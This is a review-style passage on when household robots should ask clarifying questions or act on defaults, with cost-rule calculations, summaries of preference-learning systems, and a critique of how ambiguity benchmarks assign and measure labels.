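User studies provide some evidence about how people experience a robot's questions, but they don't give designers a limit on how many to ask. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), participants rated a robot that interrupted them with questions as helpful and slightly distracting, but they did not find the interaction very comfortable. *ProCompNav* (2026) includes a study that compares how comfortable people find two ways of asking. The robot explores a room for one to three minutes and then asks three yes-or-no questions. Because the number is fixed, the study can't show how many questions people would accept.

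*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) examined how many questions people were willing to answer, though in product search rather than robotics. Each question took 6.22 seconds to answer on average, with a median of 4.1. If a household gave a robot 27 clear commands a day and the robot questioned 30% of them, answering the eight or so needless questions would take about 50 seconds at that average.

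The time itself is therefore a small burden. But a shopper is already looking at the screen, while someone who has sent a robot to the kitchen may be on the phone or in the shower. If the robot waits for an answer, it won't have heated the soup by the time the user comes back. A realistic penalty for asking a question would have to include that delay.

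## When should a robot use a default instead of asking about preferences?

A robot should act on a default when a wrong guess is unlikely or easy to put right, and ask when guessing is expected to cause more trouble than a question would. The chance of a wrong guess is hard to estimate. On one set of kitchen tasks, language models given no information about the user picked the preferred option only about half the time. Rules learned from a short conversation raised this to 83%, but such rules can go out of date or apply only in some situations.

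### The cost rule

Suppose the robot's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs M minutes and a question costs A minutes. The robot should ask if

(1 − p) × M > A.

With a question that costs one minute, the rule gives these results:

| Case | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, weak favorite | 30% | 4 minutes | 1.2 minutes | Ask |
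| Mug, strong favorite | 10% | 4 minutes | 0.4 minutes | Guess |
| Rare but serious mistake | 1% | 500 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |

The robot should ask when it is less than 75% sure in the mug example, and when it is less than 99.8% sure in the example of the serious mistake.

Decision theorists worked out this kind of comparison in the 1960s under the name "value of information", and Derner uses similar reasoning to calculate thresholds. A program should do the arithmetic, because stating the penalties in a prompt is unreliable. Derner cites earlier studies in which stated penalties hardly changed when a model abstained, or changed it much less than they should have.

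### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the user's answer is correct. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), which is about robots that have already run into trouble, assumes instead that 80% of answers are correct, 15% are uninformative and 5% are wrong. With those rates and a 70% favorite, asking about the mug costs

1 + 0.15 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.38 minutes,

because the robot still has to guess after an uninformative answer and brings the wrong mug after a wrong one. Guessing costs 1.2 minutes, so it is now the better choice. People usually know which mug they want, but a robot can mishear them or ask a confusing question.

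The rule also needs a reasonably accurate probability, although errors in it do little harm when the possible mistake is small. A robot that is 90% sure of the mug but right only 70% of the time will guess when it should ask, which wastes 0.2 minutes on average. For the 500-minute loss, the robot should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%, and planners' confidence is far less accurate than that. A designer would do better to list the actions that are hard to reverse and have the robot confirm them whenever there is any real doubt.

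The burden of answering questions is also hard to compare, because people value their attention differently. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their belongings. One participant enjoyed chatting while working, and another found the many detailed questions disruptive. A third preferred a few interruptions to worrying afterward that the robot had missed something. PACT's utility score can't reflect these differences because it treats every question alike.

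Some systems weigh the cost of interrupting but not the cost of a mistake. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when

H > C × log n,

where H is its uncertainty about the person's goal, n is the number of plausible goals and C is the cost of interrupting. With two options at 70% and 30%, H is 0.61 and log 2 is 0.69, so the robot asks if C is below about 0.88. That holds whether the options are two mugs or two medicines.

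### Ask, announce or remember?

*AmbiK* scores its preference tasks on the assumption that a robot should always ask about preferences because it can't infer them. This is reasonable for a new user, but asking helps only if the robot can use the answers. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested models on household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. The models asked too few questions and often failed to follow the answers they got.

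*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark to test REVOIR, a system built around the cost rule. REVOIR keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants. It simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much that answer would improve its plan, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

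When its prompt included other users' profiles, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences for users it had no information about. A system that always asked satisfied about half. Without those profiles, REVOIR satisfied no more preferences than the system that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. All the users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how real people would react to either system.

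A second position is that the robot should act on a reversible default and say so. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, lean toward this approach. Under them, a model should usually attempt the task unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear. When the uncertainty is minor, it may be better to state an assumption that the user can correct.

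Suppose the robot announces "I'll bring the ceramic mug", which takes 0.2 minutes of the user's attention, and an early correction reduces the loss from four minutes to one. With a 70% favorite, the expected cost is

0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5 minutes,

which is better than either asking or guessing silently. If the user misses half of the announcements, the cost rises to 0.95 minutes, barely better than a question. With a 1% chance of a 500-minute loss, the same robot would expect to lose about 2.7 minutes, so it should ask and wait for an answer.

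REVOIR can take corrections into account. In a question-answering test, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct a wrong answer than when they couldn't. But a robot's mistakes can take longer to fix than a chatbot's answer, which can be rewritten in seconds. A robot that has poured coffee into the wrong mug has to find another and wash the first.

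The third position is to learn a preference once and reuse it, which can justify asking early. With a 90% favorite, a one-minute question isn't worthwhile for a single mug, but if the answer prevents an average loss of 0.4 minutes every morning, by the third day it has saved more time than the question took. A robot that remembers corrections could instead guess and learn the same thing from its first mistake. Asking first is then worthwhile mainly if that mistake would have serious consequences or if the user would accept the wrong mug without complaining.

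Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, used 40 simulated users to compare learning preferences by asking beforehand with learning them from corrections. In later tasks without any feedback, an agent succeeded 54.1% of the time if it had learned only by asking, 67.9% if it had learned only from corrections, and 70.5% if it had used both. An agent with no memory succeeded 32.3% of the time. Corrections taught the agent more than asking did, but it received them only after making mistakes.

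### Asking only when the answer would change the plan

A robot can be unsure what a user likes and still know what to do next. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a robot that puts groceries in a refrigerator after seeing two examples of how the user does it. The examples usually fit several rules. If the user put milk and juice on the top shelf, the rule could be "drinks on top" or "cartons on top".

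APRICOT works as follows:

1. A language model writes five possible preferences that fit both examples, and the program gives each a probability of 20%.
2. A planner makes the best plan for each preference.
3. The program looks for one plan that would be nearly as good as the best plan whichever preference is right. If it finds one, the robot uses that plan without asking.
4. Otherwise, the robot picks the yes-or-no question with the highest information gain, the measure that Terashima and colleagues also use. It updates the probabilities after the answer and returns to step 3.

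In step 3, the program calculates each plan's expected disadvantage. This is the share of items the plan would put in the wrong place, compared with the best available plan, averaged over the five preferences. The limit is 0.07. Suppose there are five items and the preferences differ only on the yogurt. If it belongs on the top shelf under four preferences and in the middle under one, a plan that puts it on top has an expected disadvantage of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the robot acts. If the split is three to two, the figure is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the robot asks.

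In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT found a preference that led to a fully correct plan 58% of the time, asking 2.15 questions on average. A system that summarized the examples without asking questions succeeded 35% of the time. Two systems in which a language model decided what to ask and when to stop reached 39% and 43%, with about 7.7 and 4 questions. One of them asked about every possible preference for a category until it ran out of questions.

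APRICOT still failed in 42% of cases, although a single misplaced item counted as a failure. It also assumes that the right preference is among its five candidates. If it isn't, even a perfect answer can only lead the robot to the best of five wrong preferences. Like KnowNo's cutoff, the limit of 0.07 stays the same no matter how serious a mistake would be.

### Inferring a default from what the user does

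*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) tries to learn what help a user wants without asking. It tracks which tasks users do themselves and which they give to the robot. GPT-5.4 rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as lifting, bending down and memory. A simple statistical model then uses the past week's data to learn which demands are associated with requests for help.

When a request is ambiguous, GPT-5.4 lists up to ten things the robot could do and scores how relevant each is to the situation. The program multiplies each score by the estimated chance that the user would want help with that kind of task. For example, with made-up numbers, pressing the washer's start button might score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and picking up a dropped sock 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the robot would suggest picking up the sock.

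The main test used three sets of videos that ended with the same request, "help me with the laundry". Earlier in the videos, the user had asked for help with reaching high in the first set, bending down in the second and lifting heavy things in the third. At least one of the robot's top two suggestions fit this pattern and helped to start the washer in nine of ten trials in the first set and all ten in each of the others. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fit the pattern in seven trials of the first set and six of the third.

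These results show that the same words can lead to different, sensible suggestions for different people. But the patterns were unusually consistent. In the first set, for example, the user always asked for help with reaching high. A real person might reach for a high shelf on Monday and ask for help on Tuesday because of a sore shoulder. The researchers judged the suggestions themselves and haven't yet run a user study.

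Producing the suggestions also took 56 to 76 seconds on average, and the user still had to choose one. The robot could have gotten an answer sooner by asking "What would you like me to do?" Less reasoning cut the delay to 20 to 24 seconds, but successful trials fell to 8, 10 and 7.

### Turning a conversation into rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method in which the robot asks its questions in advance. CLIPR starts with 10 or 11 example requests and the possible responses to each, but not which responses the user would choose. A language model looks for differences between the responses that might matter, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks the user about them. After at most ten questions, it writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

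Later, CLIPR asks for more information only if its accuracy drops unexpectedly. It then adopts revised rules only if they do no worse than the old ones on the decisions it has already made.

The next table compares CLIPR with a model that knows nothing about the user and with GATE, a method that keeps the conversation instead of writing rules. The last column applies the four-minute loss from the mug example to CLIPR's error rate.

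| Tasks | No information | GATE | CLIPR | Expected loss with CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen preferences from *AmbiK* | 50.3% | 64.0% | 83.3% | 0.7 minutes |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 60.3% | 67.1% | 1.3 minutes |
| Tidying a house | 28.0% | 33.8% | 47.8% | 2.1 minutes |

If asking a question takes one minute, the robot should rely on CLIPR's rules for the kitchen tasks but still ask in the other two groups of tasks. Without any information about the user, it should ask in all three. Tasks also differ in ways the average doesn't show, and a robot that could tell which of its rules were unreliable could ask only about those.

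These scores come from simulated users with one consistent, made-up profile per set of tasks. In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of situations similar to its examples, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In less familiar situations, their scores were close (87.3% and 85.3%). Nearly all participants agreed that the rules described their preferences.

CLIPR assumes that the user accepts or corrects every decision. Over months, that could be more tiresome than answering an occasional question. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay the same.

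### Where learned defaults fail

Preferences often depend on the situation. For *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five older adults about 74 to 85 household tasks each. One wanted the robot to water the plants on weekdays but only give a reminder at weekends, and another was happy for it to put away pots and pans unless someone was asleep. A user who always drinks from a chipped mug may not want the robot to serve guests from it. Writing all the answers as explicit rules would have taken 76.5 rules per 100 situations, so a short list like CLIPR's will miss many exceptions.

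Changed habits cause a different problem, because a robot with a stored preference no longer detects any ambiguity. When Liang and colleagues changed their simulated users' preferences, the agent that learned only by asking beforehand did worse than the one with no memory (35.7% against 44.8%). It rarely asked because it was confident in its old notes. The agent that also learned from corrections reached 68.8%. Chat assistants also rely on outdated preferences. In a test of expired preferences in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the best system used them 25.7% of the time and the weakest 51.4%.

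Deleting old preferences doesn't fully solve the problem, because habits can come back. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated homes in which a resident fell ill, recovered and fell ill again, which changed where things like glasses and laptops were. Some robots kept only written summaries. Of 426 notes about where objects had moved during the first illness, none mentioned that anyone was sick. When the illness returned, these robots' accuracy fell about as sharply as the first time, while robots that kept a record of every sighting lost only about half as much. The study tested finding objects, but a preference note such as "prefers tea" could cause the same problem if it leaves out "when ill".

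A robot can also learn too broad a rule about when to ask. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told a software agent to delete a file without checking first. The agent saved a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". A robot that drew the same conclusion from "just bring me a mug" might stop asking about medicines.

When several people share a home, the robot has to know whose preference applies. The five people whom Patel and Chernova interviewed agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (an average kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Separate profiles help with personal requests, such as for a drink, if the robot recognizes who is speaking and who the drink is for. They don't settle where the milk goes in a shared refrigerator. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) points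 out that earlier methods mostly assumed a single user and did not address such conflicts.

Finally, a default may reflect the model's tendencies rather than the user's preferences, as when GPT-5.4 picked the "ugliest" mug in RoboAbstention. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on about 8,000 household situations in which values conflict. The models tended to favor safety and accommodating people, and seldom chose the option that protected privacy. When the prompt prioritized a value that conflicted with these tendencies, the models still chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. A planner may therefore fail to follow a user's preference even when that preference is stored.

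Users can catch some of these errors if the robot shows them what it has stored. One participant in *EgoAsk* complained that the robot said it had remembered something without saying what. CLIPR's rules are easy to read. In an excerpt from its user study, a participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the stored rule was "after lunch". If shown the rule, the participant could have corrected it in a few seconds. Left uncorrected, it could lead the robot to withhold coffee at 1 pm.

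## Who decides whether a command is ambiguous?

The researchers who build a test, or annotators following their instructions, usually decide whether a command is ambiguous. They rarely consult the person who gave it. Researchers define ambiguity differently, so the same command can count as ambiguous in one benchmark and clear in another. High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are correct, because they may agree only because they followed the same instructions.

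### How five benchmarks got their labels

| Benchmark | Source of the commands | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| SaGC | GPT-3.5, expanding 105 handwritten examples | The prompt requested each label, and four validators checked the results |
| AmbiK | Two language models, Mistral and ChatGPT | Three members of the research team |
| RoboAbstention | Templates | Rules applied to a model's description of the image |
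| Ambi3D | Language models and human experts | Three annotators per command, who all had to agree |
| VAGUEBENCH | Shortened versions of existing commands | Three experts, who all had to agree that the command was still clear |

For SaGC, Park and colleagues used a different prompt for each label. For ambiguous commands, they told GPT-3.5 to write goals that the robot could carry out but that lacked necessary information. The validators, who knew what the research was about, could accept a label, change it or discard the command. They changed about 10% of the labels. The other 90% may have been right, or the validators may have tended to accept the label they were shown.

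Some of the handwritten examples are also debatable. One of the supposedly clear commands for the cooking robot was "I just worked out help me", although the speaker could want water or a meal.

In RoboAbstention, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists the objects in each image, and a program looks for kinds of object that appear more than once. If there are two red bowls, the program can produce the command "pick up the red bowl" and label it ambiguous. Anyone can trace the label back to Claude's description of the image, but Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that the label is wrong if Claude miscounts the bowls. The label also doesn't depend on whether the user would care which bowl the robot picks up.

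The way researchers create a test can also leave clues in the wording. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* took its answerable questions from an older dataset and had annotators write the unanswerable ones. A small language model trained only on the text of the questions could tell the two groups apart 84.9% of the time. A vision-language model trained on the same task scored 86.5% with the right images and 85.9% with random ones. A high score after training on such a test may therefore show only that the model has learned how each group of questions is phrased.

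### "Cook something delicious"

The next table applies each benchmark's definition to one command. Only the SaGC entry is an actual label. The AmbiK entry follows its creators' comments on this example, and the others are interpretations.

| Benchmark | When a command is ambiguous | "Cook something delicious for me" |
|---|---|---|
| SaGC | Several answers could apply, or it has a word such as "or" or "any" | Ambiguous |
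| AmbiK | A step allows several choices, and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences | No question needed |
| RoboAbstention | Among other cases, when it depends on personal taste | Ambiguous |
| Ambi3D | Missing information forces the robot into "hazardous guesswork" or a question | Probably clear, if the ingredients are safe |
| VAGUEBENCH | Shortening it has allowed conflicting interpretations | Depends on the original command |

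*AmbiK* disputes SaGC's label, arguing that several dishes would satisfy the user, so the robot doesn't necessarily have to ask. Many users would agree. But AmbiK labels "a mug" ambiguous when there is a ceramic mug and a glass one, and most people would probably mind getting the wrong mug less than getting a dinner they disliked.

SaGC's keyword rule can cause clear commands to be labeled ambiguous. A validator following the guidelines should call "Bring me any mug" ambiguous because it contains "any", even though the word shows that the user doesn't mind which mug the robot brings.

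Some benchmarks also define ambiguity inconsistently. Ding and colleagues intend their definition to exclude harmless vagueness, but they also call a command clear only if it identifies a single target or a fixed set of targets. With two identical cups on the table, "bring me a cup" is harmlessly vague but has no single target. Under AmbiK's annotation guidelines, a command is clear if a person with ordinary knowledge could carry it out without asking, and ambiguous if a person would have questions or if it might not be obvious to a robot. When both chicken and goose eggs are available, "Crack two eggs into the blender" is both clear and ambiguous, because a person would use the chicken eggs but a robot might consider the goose eggs.

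AmbiK and VAGUEBENCH treat the same kind of omission differently. Removing the mention of the kettle from a request for tea leaves "heat up some water", which AmbiK labels ambiguous. Removing the mention of the microwave from another command leaves "heat the bread", which VAGUEBENCH treats as clear. But AmbiK's "ambiguous" label doesn't always mean that the robot should ask. AmbiK counts it as an error if the robot asks how to heat the water, so the two tests are closer in practice than their labels suggest.

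### What 95% agreement means

*AmbiK* reports that its three reviewers agreed more than 95% of the time. This sounds reassuring, but two people can agree often by chance if they give most items the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 95% of commands, and each calls 90% of them clear. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the commands, so

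kappa = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72.

With 200 commands, each annotator would call 20 ambiguous, but they would agree on only 15 of those. They would disagree about 10 of the 25 commands that at least one of them would call ambiguous.

AmbiK's kappa could be much higher or lower than this, because the paper doesn't specify what the reviewers agreed on. If they sorted ambiguous commands into preferences, common sense and safety, chance agreement would be about 38% and kappa about 0.92. If they only accepted or rejected the generated text, and each accepted 97.5% of it, they would agree 95% of the time by chance and kappa would be about zero. The reviewers could also edit the commands, which may have removed some disagreements.

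Yeke and colleagues report a kappa of 0.871, using a version of the measure for more than two annotators. It measures agreement on whether a model's reply counted as abstaining, not on whether the command was ambiguous. Pairs of the four annotators agreed on about 95% of the replies, the same rate as in the example above. Kappa is higher here because the labels were more evenly split (147 acting and 53 abstaining), which lowers the agreement expected by chance to about 61%. So people can recognize an objection when they read one, but they might still disagree about whether the robot should have objected.

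### What unanimous labels leave out

Ambi3D and VAGUEBENCH drop any command on which the three annotators disagree. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many of the borderline commands that a household robot would have to deal with.

Suppose a test includes only commands on which three randomly chosen annotators agree. If 60% of people would call a command ambiguous, all three would agree with a probability of 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, so the command would usually be dropped. In 23% of the cases where it was kept, all three would have called it unambiguous, which is the minority view. If 95% of people would call a command ambiguous, it would be kept 86% of the time. A planner can therefore do well on such a test and still struggle with borderline commands. Publishing the discarded commands with the annotators' votes would let researchers check this.

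The experts who checked VAGUEBENCH worked independently, but they read the short command together with the full one. Knowing the intended meaning could make the short command seem clearer to them than it would to someone who hadn't seen the full one.

### Commands that seemed clear to their authors

People can't always tell when their own commands are ambiguous. In *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation* (2023), Nishikawa, Aoyama and colleagues showed 15 volunteers 20 simulated scenes, each with six to eight objects on a desk. Each volunteer wrote one command per scene, telling a robot to pick up an object and put it somewhere. They were told to make the target uniquely identifiable, but an experienced annotator judged 51 of the 300 commands (17%) ambiguous. The paper also cites an earlier study that found a rate of 21%.

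The 17% includes two problems. In 31 commands, the description fit more than one object. In 24, the volunteer had misdescribed the target, as in "pick up the cat" when the scene contained a dog. Some commands had both problems. Under the definitions used for planners, the second problem is closer to a missing object or a false premise, so only about 10% of the commands were ambiguous in the usual sense. That figure also depends on a single annotator's judgment.

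Nishikawa and colleagues tested whether teaching the robot a name for each object beforehand helps. In simulation, success on the 51 problem commands rose from 31.4% to 62.7% when a name replaced the description. But for these commands, the annotator had guessed which object the volunteer meant. If a guess was wrong, the robot got credit for picking up the wrong object. The researchers could have avoided this by having each volunteer mark the target before writing the command.

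A command's author may not know what the listener can see, so the author's intention is still not enough to decide whether the command is ambiguous. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes pieces to an AI partner. The person sees the finished pattern but not the 24 pieces the AI can choose from, so "the pink spiral piece" may seem specific to the person but fit two of them. Similarly, a user calling to a robot from another room may not see the objects the robot can choose from.

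Across three OpenAI models, similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the models' expressed uncertainty hardly changed. It rose much more when the wording was vague. A benchmark of mostly vaguely worded commands could therefore overestimate how well a model detects duplicates in the scene.

Poelitz and colleagues also showed recorded turns to 210 people, who judged them as if they were the person giving instructions. When they saw only the AI's usual message and not the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves. This fell to 36% when the message described the chosen piece and expressed doubt about moves the researchers knew were wrong. So users can often correct a misreading, but only if the robot tells them how it understood the command.

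A good labeling procedure would combine the judgments of the person who wrote the command and of other people. The writer would mark every acceptable object, and several other people would then each choose an object using only the command and the robot's view. If they often chose an unacceptable object, the command would be ambiguous in a way that mattered to the writer.

### Keeping the disagreement

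All five benchmarks give each command a single label. It would often be more useful to record how many people would ask for clarification. Suppose four of five annotators who are representative of the robot's users call a command clear. The majority label is "clear", but 80% is just below the 83% at which acting becomes the better choice under Derner's penalties. The robot should therefore ask, but a test that used the majority label would count the question as an error.

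Some data already show where people disagree. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* reports that people declined to answer 99.1% of questions for which the scene lacked the necessary information, 88.6% of those with an unclear referent, and 75.2% of those that depended on taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful. Many people would answer the painting question, so a robot that did the same wouldn't be making much of a mistake.

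Researchers can also record when people ask for clarification. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) uses CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a picture and another recreates it from clip art. It treats the second player's clarification questions as signs of uncertainty and tests whether a model's uncertainty predicts those questions. This method doesn't need an outside judge, but a player who doesn't ask may still be unsure, like the Minecraft builders who built first and checked afterward.

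### How a changed label changes a score

When told "Cook something delicious for me," CLARA planned a meal instead of asking for clarification, which was scored as an error. The same plan would have counted as a success if Park and colleagues had labeled the command clear.

A few such changes can affect a comparison between methods. On SaGC, CLARA's AUROC was only 0.003 higher than normalized entropy's. Suppose CLARA scored 21 disputed problem commands above 90% of the clear ones, and normalized entropy scored them above only 40%. Removing those 21 would eliminate CLARA's lead, because AUROC averages over all 3,477 problem commands and 21 × 0.5 / 3,477 ≈ 0.003. The validators changed far more labels than that, roughly 520, although disputed labels would probably not all favor the same method.

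In AmbiK, asking for clarification counts as correct only if reviewers classify the ambiguity as a matter of preference, rather than safety or common sense. Under the guidelines, whether to wash the vegetables when a user says "make a salad" could fall into any of the three categories. Reviewers are asked to consider whether they would ask a stranger who gave them the same command. Moving 10% of the common-sense and safety commands (58 of 580) to preferences would lower the score of a planner that never asks from 79.0% to 76.1% and raise the score of one that always asks from 21.0% to 23.9%.

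Scores on small tests are even more sensitive to individual labels. On TRUST-NAV's 206 commands, the two best planners scored 85.0% and 84.0%, a difference of two commands. Changing one command's label from the first planner's answer to the second's would tie them.
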